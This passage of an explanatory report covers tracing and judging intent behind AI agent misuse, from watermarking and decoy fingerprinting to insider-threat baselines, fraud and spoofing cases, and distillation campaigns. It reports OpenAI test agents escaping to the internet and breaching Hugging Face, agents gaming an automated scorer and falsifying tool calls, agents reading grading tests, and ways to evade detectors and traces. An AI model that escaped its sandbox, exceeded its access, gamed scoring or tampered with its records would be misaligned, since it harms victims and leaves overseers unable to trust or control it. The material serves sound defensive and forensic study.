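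A malicious operator can remove such codes by rewriting everything the agent reads, so Chocron and colleagues also use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Any one property appears in many sessions, so the authorised body secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor reports a match when a session contains enough of them. In the results below, the researchers planted five properties and required four for a match, or three in conversations.

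| Setting | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the whole list of properties and alters any it finds. This worked well in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. It also damaged what the agent read, and in a separate test with nine planted properties, it removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages.

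The false-match rate may be the greater difficulty, because the vendor has to search every session active in the window. Among 10,000 active conversations, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. Planting nine properties and requiring six of them for a match reduces the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for review. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may also be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text.

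The protocol cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware. It also needs a vendor that keeps logs, so a zero-retention contract could leave nothing to search. The authorised body usually has to plant the signal while the agent is still active. Planting may not always be necessary, because the definition of a canary includes any long string in the agent's input that is unique within the window. If a victim's server sent the agent an error message with a unique request number, the vendor could search for that number afterwards. The published tests used only planted signals.

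A victim who doesn't know which vendor to ask may be able to narrow the choice. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that identify the model behind an attack and its scaffolding, also called a harness. Each decoy offers something an attacker wants, such as passwords, but requires a few steps first. One asks the caller to state which model it runs on and then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note. The researchers compare the writing with samples from known models.

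Attacking agents often give their real model's name, but mix it with false ones. One run of Grok-4.6 contacted a decoy 123 times and gave 41 different names, not counting variations in spelling, date and vendor prefix. The researchers accept the first valid name that isn't on a list of placeholders and names that agents commonly borrow. Across 15 models and three decoys, this rule alone identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs. Writing style alone identified it in only 36% to 54%, but helped when the agent had given no usable name. Combining the two identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected writing.

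Another decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses an agent was running in 92% of the time. It uses differences in how harnesses handle ordinary events. Some harnesses shorten passwords before the model sees them, so an agent that tries to log in with a shortened password reveals which harness it is running in. Others can be identified by how long they wait for a reply.

In a separate test, the researchers told agents to give a false model name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy from the stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Ignoring any stated name for which the defender has no writing sample raised combined accuracy back to 79%. This worked partly because all three false names belonged to models outside the study. An operator who chose a well-known model's name would probably defeat this remedy.

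Decoys have to be in place before the attacker arrives, and they identify only the model, which thousands of customers may share. Chocron and colleagues point out that this kind of fingerprint cannot distinguish between those customers' accounts. A victim could use it to learn which vendor to approach, but the vendor would still have to find the session.

### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without either method, by comparing evidence from two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that an autonomous agent system had run code on the company's servers, collected credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they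 contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and reconstructed the timeline and the list of affected credentials within hours. They still didn't know which model had carried out the attack or who was running it, and they reported the attack to the police.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected an agent probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Probing a network is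 roughly what a hacking test involves, which may help explain why the alert caused so little alarm. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. They closed the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents broke out to the internet the next day.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the tests again, and at first they saw no connection to Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had been using at an outside storage service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its systems.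 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as a favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned of its role in the intrusion.

The matching credentials made a common source possible but did not prove it. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its own investigation. This was stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave both. Hugging Face had this evidence but connected it to OpenAI only after OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI announced the link on July 21 and later contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the incident, as Fortune (2026) reported.

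After the company was identified, investigators still had to determine which agents had taken part. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the activity. Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so even an action record can mislead if an agent can tamper with it.

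### What a successful trace leaves open

Hugging Face's log showed stolen credentials, break-ins and the copying of private data, all of which would fit an ordinary theft. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, to get passing marks on tasks that were often impossible. METR based that conclusion on the agents' messages and reasoning traces, which OpenAI held, and Hugging Face could not have reached it from the attack log alone.

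The agents' commands do not establish what OpenAI's staff intended, because a criminal group could have used the same commands to steal the same data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He said this on the day OpenAI announced its role, when Hugging Face already knew whose agents they were and had heard OpenAI's explanation that they came from a test.

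Tracing the sales manager's export would help if an outsider had stolen the account. If the manager ordered the export, even a perfect trace would lead from the model vendor to the company's account and then to `sales_manager`, the name already in the database log, without revealing the manager's purpose.

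## Comparing the case with normal behaviour, as insider-threat investigators do

When a trace ends at `sales_manager`, someone with a valid account did something the account allowed, a problem insider-threat investigators deal with routinely. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the threat that a person will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. A manager who sold the customer list and a manager who shared it by mistake would both fit this definition. Insider misuse is the closest human parallel to the misuse of an agent, because the access is authorised and only the purpose is wrong.

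Insider-threat investigators compare a person's action with a baseline of normal behaviour, taken from that person's past or from colleagues in similar jobs.

### Building a baseline and scoring a deviation

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built and tested several detectors of this kind. The simplest spends a learning period recording what each person, device and program does. It then flags combinations that are new, such as a manager opening a table for the first time, and volumes far from the usual ones. For database reads, Canale takes the logarithm of the number of rows a person reads from a table in an hour, and calculates

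z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of earlier values for the same person, table and hour of the day. If there are fewer than five earlier values, the detector uses values from the person's other hours, then from the person's other tables, and finally from other people who read the same table.

Suppose the manager's earlier exports usually covered one region, and the base-10 logarithms of their sizes have a mean of 3.3 (about 2,000 rows) and a standard deviation of 0.4. The 48,000-row export has a logarithm of 4.68, which gives a z-score of about 3.5 and makes it very unusual for this manager. But the other sales managers export most of the table before every mailing, and the logarithms of their export sizes have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Compared with theirs, the same export has a z-score of 0.6, which is ordinary.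 Both scores are correct, and both would be the same whether this was the manager's first big mailing or first theft.

One unusual event is weak evidence, so Canale also combines signals into a risk score r for each person. Each new signal has a weight w between 0 and 1, which is lower for rules that fire often, and updates the risk by

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5, such as an unusual volume and a new destination, raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so a signal of 0.5 falls to about 0.03 after a day. A thief who exports one region each day could therefore stay below the threshold.

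Some newer detectors use a language model instead. Developers write out each employee's day as text, train the model on the days of employees with no known misuse, and score a new day by how badly the model predicts it. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that such a score partly reflects who the employee is. The text included profile fields, such as the person's place in the organisation and personality scores, and the model could predict these badly even on an ordinary day. When the score counted only behaviour, the probability that it ranked an insider's day of misuse above one of the same person's normal days rose from 0.68 to 0.85.

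The standard evaluation hides this problem because 99.5% of its comparisons are between days of different people. A company investigating one manager needs to compare that person's own days with each other. Looking inside the model doesn't provide evidence of motive either. Angdembay removed five internal features that had been most active on days of misuse, and the model's predictions got worse, but no worse on those days than on matched normal days.

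### Results on the CERT data

Most research on insider detection uses the CERT datasets, which simulate an organisation's logs of logins, emails, web visits, files and removable drives. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one widely used release, r4.2, covers 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities. Of these, 7,316, or about one in 4,500, are abnormal actions that experts inserted for 70 employees. Canale ran several methods on this release after a 30-day learning period.

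| Method | Insiders found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the order of each person's actions | 100% | 12,399 |
| Separate baselines for each person or device | 89% | 291 |
| Signals combined across linked people and devices | 47% | 5.4 |
| Signals combined for each person or device | 46% | 1.5 |

An organisation of 1,000 people could perhaps review five alarms a day, but if it accepted only that many, it would miss half the insiders. The separate baselines catch far more insiders, but only about one in 200 of their alarms concerns an insider. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a similar improvement from combining sources, which cut false alarms from about 80 a day under simple rules to about 6. It also reports that a language-model method raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but caught almost no insiders.

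Results on real logs are much worse. Canale also used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering a period when authorised testers broke into accounts. The separate baselines found 37% of the 169 test cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, none of the standard methods found any of the cases. The testers' logins looked like the millions of legitimate logins in which an employee uses a computer for the first time. The records came from a single system and had nothing linking accounts to devices or jobs, so a company with fuller records might do better.

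Even with fuller records, the detector has to measure the right thing. In Canale's own simulated company, which has 35 sources of logs, none of the methods that raised a manageable number of alarms caught a read of a whole database table, which is what the manager's agent did. After Canale added the hourly volume baseline, the system caught 14 of 15 such reads. A version that ignored the time of day raised ten false alarms, all on nightly backups. But Canale designed this baseline after seeing the gap, and the share of attacks that tuned rules caught fell from 85% to 22% when the attacks were ones nobody had in mind during tuning.

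In the same simulation, using a language model to screen the alarms removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. It removed more of the attacks when the attacker wrote cover stories into the logs.

### What synthetic data cannot show

Glasser and Lindauer, who made the synthetic CERT data, warned about its limits in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). They write that synthetic data can test whether a detector finds the people in the top 0.1% for use of USB drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious, because the designers decide how behaviour relates to malice. Without comparable real data, they chose most of the settings by judgement. Researchers who later switched to real data found it far messier.

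In one scenario, an employee becomes angry after layoffs and uploads documents to Dropbox. The script makes the employee less punctual and adds the uploads to the web log. A detector that catches this person has found traces that the designers chose to add, which is little evidence that it would catch a thief whose export looks like last month's mailing. The false-alarm rate also depends on how much the designers varied the honest employees' behaviour.

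The CERT data are also old. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that they predate language models and contain no chat threads, support tickets or shared documents, where a modern company might record why somebody needed a customer list. Although the data are simulated, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* describes CERT as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and treats its result as evidence of performance outside simulation. An investigator who relies on a detector's published accuracy should check whether the test used data from real employees.

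### Intruders who use the system's own tools

Baselines are weakest when an intruder does what administrators routinely do. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which CISA wrote with other agencies from five countries, covers "living off the land", in which intruders use programs already on the system instead of bringing their own. CISA teams test government networks by attacking them in this way, and the defenders rarely detect the attacks.

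The agencies describe several causes. Many organisations have no baseline. Others exempt tools such as PsExec, which runs commands on other computers, from their alerts because administrators need them so often. Automated accounts, including those used by vulnerability scanners, perform so many powerful and suspicious-looking actions that analysts can't keep up with the alerts. Detection rules that look for exact wording are easy to avoid. For example, one Windows command that intruders use accepts `ac i ntds` as a short form of `activate instance ntds`. Security staff also often work apart from the administrators who could tell them what is normal.

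Part of the remedy is to reduce the range of normal behaviour. The agencies advise companies to decide who may use each tool and for what, enforce that as policy, and raise an alert on any other use. They also recommend storing logs where nobody can alter them and keeping baselines up to date. However, if an intruder has been inside for months, an updated baseline may count the intruder's activity as normal.

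A company's agent resembles those automated accounts because it runs queries all day with broad permissions. If the company allowed only two people to order a full export, an order from anyone else would stand out. But if the manager were one of the two, the restriction would not help establish the purpose of the export.

### Looking for a reason outside the log

Hospitals have a similar problem with staff who look up patients out of curiosity. They give staff broad access because strict rules could delay treatment, so a nurse snooping on a celebrity leaves the same log entry as a nurse treating one. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed searching the hospital's other records for a reason why the employee would open that patient's file, rather than checking whether the access was unusual.

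The access log records the time, the employee, the patient and the action. An explanation is a path that starts at the patient in a log entry, passes through other tables and ends at the employee in the same entry. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record, the program looks in the appointments table for a row that names both. Alice's appointment with another doctor counts only if a further table links that doctor to Dave, for example by placing them in the same department. Each pattern is a template that can explain thousands of accesses, and the program can find common templates automatically for an administrator to approve.

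Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the files of 124,000 patients. Four simple templates explained 90% of accesses: an appointment with the employee, a visit with the employee, a document the employee had written, or an earlier access by the employee. The last template accounted for most of these. The other three explained only about 11% of the accesses in which an employee opened a patient's file for the first time in the log. Appointments name the doctor but usually not the nurses, pharmacists and radiologists who also need the file.

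To fill the gap, the researchers used the access log to infer who works with whom. If n people opened a patient's file, the file adds 1/n² to the strength of the link between any two of them. A file that two people opened adds 1/4, and one that ten opened adds 1/100. A clustering program then sorted staff into groups, some of which clearly matched real units such as the cancer centre. With these groups, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day. In another test, which added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the templates explained about 73% of first accesses.

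Some of the 94% of accesses that were explained may still have been improper. A snooper's second look at a file counts as explained because the snooper had opened it before. Snooping on a patient of one's own clinic would often count as explained too, because a colleague has an appointment with that patient. The researchers tested for wrong explanations by pairing staff and patients at random. Only about three in 10,000 possible pairs occurred in the real log, so random pairs rarely looked plausible. But real snoopers may well choose colleagues or patients on their own ward, and the study had no confirmed cases of snooping to test.

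An unexplained access isn't proof of snooping either. If the 94% rate held all week, about 270,000 accesses would remain unexplained. Many of the unexplained accesses came from staff whose work the available tables didn't record, such as the anaesthesiology department and a team of nurses who help with drips throughout the hospital.

The method suits the customer export well because the company can look for a mailing that needed the full list that week and check whether the manager was working on it. Suppose that 95% of honest full exports coincide with such a mailing, but only 30% of thefts do. Finding no mailing then multiplies the odds of theft by 14 (70% divided by 5%), and finding one divides them by about 3. But a thief who knows the schedule can wait for the next mailing, which would make a matching mailing much weaker evidence of innocence.

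### The case of Lucia de Berk

Comparisons with normal behaviour can also contribute to the conviction of an innocent person. Dutch police arrested the nurse Lucia de Berk in 2001 on suspicion of murdering patients, and the case rested partly on how many deaths and emergencies occurred during her shifts. She received a life sentence and was not cleared until 2010 (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*).

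*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a 2022 Royal Statistical Society report by Green, Gill and colleagues, points out that murder investigators usually know someone was killed and have to find out who did it. With a cluster of hospital deaths, they also have to find out whether anyone killed the patients. Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023) quotes Gill's warning that investigators may assume there is a murderer and "selectively focus on evidence that supports that assumption". If they look harder at deaths on one nurse's shifts, they will find more suspicious deaths there, which will seem to confirm their original suspicion.

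Coincidence is also more likely than it seems when investigators pick the suspect because of the pattern. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, all honest, and looks for behaviour that each has a one in 1,000 chance of showing. The chance that at least one employee shows it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That employee's record will look damning, but it would be badly misleading to tell a court that the odds against a coincidence were 1,000 to 1.

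In the export case, the company at least knows there was a leak, but not that it came from the manager's session. If it searches every employee's history for odd exports and settles on the manager, it can't then treat the oddness of the manager's exports as new evidence. It could reduce the risk of this mistake by writing down what counts as suspicious before it looks, and by having someone judge the sessions without knowing whose they are. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases* calls for all parties in such trials to consult professional statisticians, and a company about to dismiss someone over an anomaly score could do the same.

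### What "normal" can mean for an agent

An employee's habits usually change slowly, but an agent's can change overnight when the company installs a new model or edits the system prompt. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used records of agents in real use to derive six stable traits that differ between models, including how much they plan and how talkative they are. Models' profiles on these traits shifted between generations, so comparing a case with a baseline from before an update might flag the update itself. The investigator should compare the case only with sessions that had the same model, prompt and tools, and there may not be many.

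As with OpenClaw, behaviour also varies within one configuration. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) tested how well past behaviour predicts a coding agent's next action. The prediction was right 82% of the time for Agentless, whose program largely fixes the order of steps, and 50% of the time for an agent based on Claude 3.5 that chose its own steps. The second result was 33 percentage points better than a simple guess, so the Claude-based agent had habits, but half its ordinary actions still departed from the prediction.

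Unrequested actions are also too common to be alarming in themselves. *AgentSpy* (2026) found agents exploring the computer they ran on, contacting services irrelevant to the task and reading the tests that would grade their work. In the third run of a citation-checking task, one agent searched the web without being asked. A strange search shortly before a harmful export may therefore be something the agent does anyway.

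Tests of detectors for hijacked agents confirm the difficulty. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on both ordinary and attacked sessions, which gives them more information than a baseline built only from ordinary sessions. One detector ranked an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would still raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of plain harmless sessions and 39% of difficult harmless ones, so its precision depended heavily on what honest users were doing.

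When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, to simulate giving the agent a new set, the same detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. An attacker could also evade the detector by lengthening the text that carried the hidden instructions. Adding 1,200 characters cut the share of attacks it caught from 77% to 3%, although the researchers didn't check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent. On sessions from a second benchmark, none of the trained detectors did better than chance.

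A monitor called AlignmentCheck did much better on that benchmark, ranking the attacked session higher 93% of the time. Like explanation-based auditing, it looks for a reason for each action, using a language model to judge whether the action serves the user's request. It therefore doesn't need a history of normal sessions. However, it still flagged 17% of harmless sessions when it ran on an open model. It also can't expose a dishonest manager who asked for the export, because the export does serve the manager's request.

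*ADR* (2026) reports how analysts judged alerts from a system monitoring agents at a real company. They classed 34% as true and 49% as false. The other 17% were correct detections with no malicious purpose, mostly of the company's own security staff testing its defences. Those staff had done what an attacker would do, so the analysts had to know the staff's job to clear them. The percentages cover only sessions that the system flagged, so they don't show how much misuse it missed.

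An agent also removes some of the clues that insider investigators rely on. A manager stealing a list by hand might open unfamiliar tables, try several searches or work at odd hours, but one using an agent may type only a sentence. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes an agent's next action as depending on what has happened so far, the goal it has received and the tools it can use. The manager's private purpose isn't among these, so no baseline of the agent's behaviour can separate a thief from an honest manager who types the same request in the same circumstances. Investigators can still compare the manager's requests with that manager's earlier ones and with those of other managers.

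The agent's own past behaviour is more useful for checking whether it exceeded its instructions. If the saved request was for a summary of spring sales, the company can count how many earlier sessions with similar requests and the same configuration ended in a full export. If three in 200 did, overreach would be a serious possibility. Finding none would be reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is 75 times the rate of misuse in the invented company with 20 cases in 100,000 sessions.

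## Inferring intent from repeated conduct, as fraud investigators do

Banks investigate many frauds in which the payment record is complete and genuine. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, so the real account holder logs in and approves the payment. In first-party fraud, a customer buys something with their own card and then falsely claims that somebody else did. Either record could come from an honest payment. Investigators therefore look beyond the transaction, often at what the same people did on other occasions.

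### Payments that the account holder really made

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, reports 248,070 cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. About three-quarters of the losses came from "malicious payee" fraud, in which victims pay the person they meant to pay but never receive the goods or investment. Checking the payee's name doesn't help, because the name is right. Comparing the payment with the customer's usual spending may not help either, since these scams often start with small payments.

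A builder who takes a deposit without intending to do the work leaves the same bank entry as one who takes a deposit and then goes bankrupt. In Britain, the difference affects whether the customer gets the money back, because the rules that make banks reimburse victims exclude civil disputes. The UK's payments regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that customers made about 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026. Of these, 301,500 were in scope, and victims recovered 88% of the money lost in the in-scope claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, which leaves little time to find out what a builder intended.

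One unhappy customer is consistent with either builder. Thirty customers who all paid deposits and got nothing are much more likely if the builder is a fraud. Banks can see such a pattern only if they pool their data, and UK Finance's report describes shared datasets that connect accounts and transactions across institutions. Banks also use live signals from mobile networks and watch how customers behave in their banking apps, which can look odd even when the login is valid. (The report's foreword, which recommends pooled and behavioural data, comes from two companies that sell fraud-detection tools.)

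Sometimes the evidence is simpler. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and returned to their bank branch to pay another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. Branch staff called the police, who arrested the two people in it.

To counter first-party fraud, Visa (2023) lets an online merchant answer a disputed charge with the customer's purchase history. The merchant must produce two earlier purchases, made 120 to 365 days before the dispute, that the customer never reported as fraud. These must match the disputed purchase on at least two of four details (login, delivery address, device and network address), including either the device or the network address. If they do, Visa makes the card's issuer liable instead of the merchant. The 120 days presumably give a real victim time to notice and report a thief's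 purchases.

A matching history is good evidence that the same person, or at least the same household, made all three purchases, but it is much weaker evidence of dishonesty. The history would also match if a child had used a parent's tablet or a customer didn't recognise the merchant's name on a bank statement. Das writes in *Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0) in the Pre-dispute and Pre-arbitration Environments* that many disputes are false, and cites a rise of nearly 30% in chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) between 2019 and 2021. But sales without the physical card grew by 51% over the same period, so the rise in chargebacks does not by itself suggest that customers became less honest.

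### Spoofing and the cancelled order

Traders in financial markets may withdraw an order that nobody has accepted yet. High-frequency traders, whose programs place and withdraw orders within fractions of a second, withdraw most of theirs. Spoofers place large orders to make other traders believe that demand or supply has changed, so that the price moves. The US Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010, defining it as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The exchange logs an order and then a cancellation whether the trader changed their mind or never meant to trade.

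Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, did this for about ten weeks from August 2011. The judge who wrote the appeal court's opinion, Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round of trading in copper futures:

1. Coscia placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32,755, above the market price.
2. He placed large orders to buy at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. Demand seemed to be rising, and his five contracts sold at 32,755.
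3. He placed a small order to buy five contracts at 32,750, and large orders to sell a total of 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765. Now there seemed to be a glut, the price fell, and his small order went through.
4. His program immediately cancelled the large orders.

One round of Coscia's trading took about two-thirds of a second and gained the smallest possible price step on five contracts. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

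Nobody disputed that he had cancelled nearly all the large orders. Prosecutors had to prove that he already intended to cancel them when he placed them. Part of their evidence was statistical:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
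| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Coscia's average order was about 16 times the size of his average completed trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use one order size and have one cancellation rate. Coscia had two order sizes and two cancellation rates. Comparing his large orders with his small ones is especially useful because the same trader placed both in the same market at the same moment, so differences in skill or market conditions can't explain the gap between them.

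Coscia's share of cancellations is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems. He accounted for 96% of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange during the two months he used the software there, but a trader who places most of the orders in a market will probably make most of the cancellations too, whatever the purpose.

Coscia argued in his defence that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them, some traders did, and the orders at times put up to $50 million at risk. He also argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs.

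For a single order, this argument is nearly right. In Chicago, 99.92% of Coscia's large orders went unfilled, while the defence put the figure for an ordinary high-frequency trader at 98%. An unfilled order is therefore only about 1.02 times more probable from a trader like Coscia, which is almost no evidence. But these ratios multiply across orders. If the orders were independent, about 270 of them at Coscia's fill rate would on average multiply the odds that the trader is like Coscia by 100, even allowing for the occasional filled order, which lowers those odds.

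The orders were not independent, because one pair of programs placed them all. The calculation also shows only that Coscia's fill rate was lower than other traders', not why. A trader who honestly placed every order far from the market price, hoping for a bargain, would also have a low fill rate month after month. Repetition can rule out chance but not an innocent explanation that would also repeat. Coscia's large orders moved towards the market price and disappeared once the small order had traded, which doesn't look like bargain hunting. The prosecutors also had evidence of what he had asked for.

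### The programmer's testimony

Coscia had commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders when the small order had filled completely, when a large order had begun to fill, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds.

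The last of these rules is the hardest to reconcile with wanting to trade. Someone who wants fifty contracts and gets five would not usually cancel the order for the other forty-five. When the regulator's lawyers asked Coscia why the small orders had no such rule, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that the rule reduced his risk, which he had thought was common sense. It did reduce his risk, but a trader worried about the risk of a large order could have placed a smaller one.

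A jury convicted Coscia in November 2015 on six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) recounts. He received a three-year prison sentence and appealed, arguing among other things that the law was too vague and the evidence of intent insufficient.

Ripple answered the vagueness argument by saying that the intent requirement itself separates spoofing from lawful trading. Lawful traders may place orders that lapse unless the market can fill them at once, or that become active only at a certain price, but they want to trade if the condition is met. The court found that Coscia intended to cancel his large orders in every case. The 98% figure didn't help him because his own conduct clearly fell within the ban, and a defendant in that position can't object that the law might be unclear for someone else.

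Ripple accepted that a person's state of mind is usually difficult or impossible to prove directly, and that juries may infer it from circumstances. The fill rates, the short life of the orders, the order sizes and the programmer's testimony were together enough for a reasonable jury to convict, although no single item necessarily proved spoofing. That standard is lower than it may sound, since an appeal court does not reweigh the evidence and asks only whether any rational jury could have reached the verdict. Law360 (2017) reported that Ripple singled out the programmer's testimony at the hearing as critical to showing Coscia's intent.

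### Repetition and design in an agent's records

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to Coscia's thousands of orders is a set of sessions, perhaps spread over many accounts. The closest to the programmer's testimony is whatever the operator wrote in advance: the system prompt, configuration, scheduled tasks and any scripts the agent can run. Investigators can also interview the person who set up the agent.

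Suppose the manager in the customer export example had saved an instruction for the agent to copy every export to a personal storage account and then delete the record of the copy. A manager might copy a file to personal storage for convenience, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for hiding the copy. The instruction would be useful evidence even if the agent had followed it only once.

Design evidence is weaker for agents than it was for Coscia, for two reasons. His programs followed their rules exactly, so the rules explained the orders. An agent interprets its instructions and may act for some other reason, such as a hidden command in an email, so the investigator has to show that the saved instruction led to the export. The investigator also has to find out who wrote that instruction and when, because it may not have been the manager. An agent can edit its own standing tasks,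 as OpenClaw did, and an attacker can plant entries in its memory.

Repetition is also weaker evidence of intent when software does the repeating. If someone sets up a nightly report incorrectly, the agent may export the whole customer table every night for a month, and the log would show thirty exports caused by one mistake. Thirty exports that the manager had requested separately would be better evidence of a consistent purpose, though an honest manager who sends a weekly mailing might request them too.

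Changes in the pattern of conduct can reveal more about intent than the number of repetitions. A misconfigured report stops when the company blocks the account, but a person who wants the data may open another account, split the request into smaller parts or move to a different tool.

### Distillation campaigns

The largest published AI cases of this kind concern distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

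Anthropic gives an example, approximating the prompts it saw, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any company might write such a prompt. The volume per account need not stand out either, since 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

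Volume and repetition alone would be weak evidence, because a company testing a new product might also send one template thousands of times. Coordination between accounts is harder to explain innocently. The accounts that Anthropic links to DeepSeek had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to spread the load and avoid detection. A legitimate customer could have bought a larger plan, unless they were in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access. Fraudulent accounts are therefore good evidence that someone was evading Anthropic's restrictions, but someone in China who only wanted to use Claude would have had the same reason to evade them.

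When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out, so switching quickly is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic relied more on request metadata and technical infrastructure, and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

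Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Its software added a fixed prompt to each request. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering, and is a kind of design evidence that Anthropic could find in the requests without a witness. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

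Some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access from the same resellers. An investigator who treated everything from one account as the work of one customer would have merged separate campaigns. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

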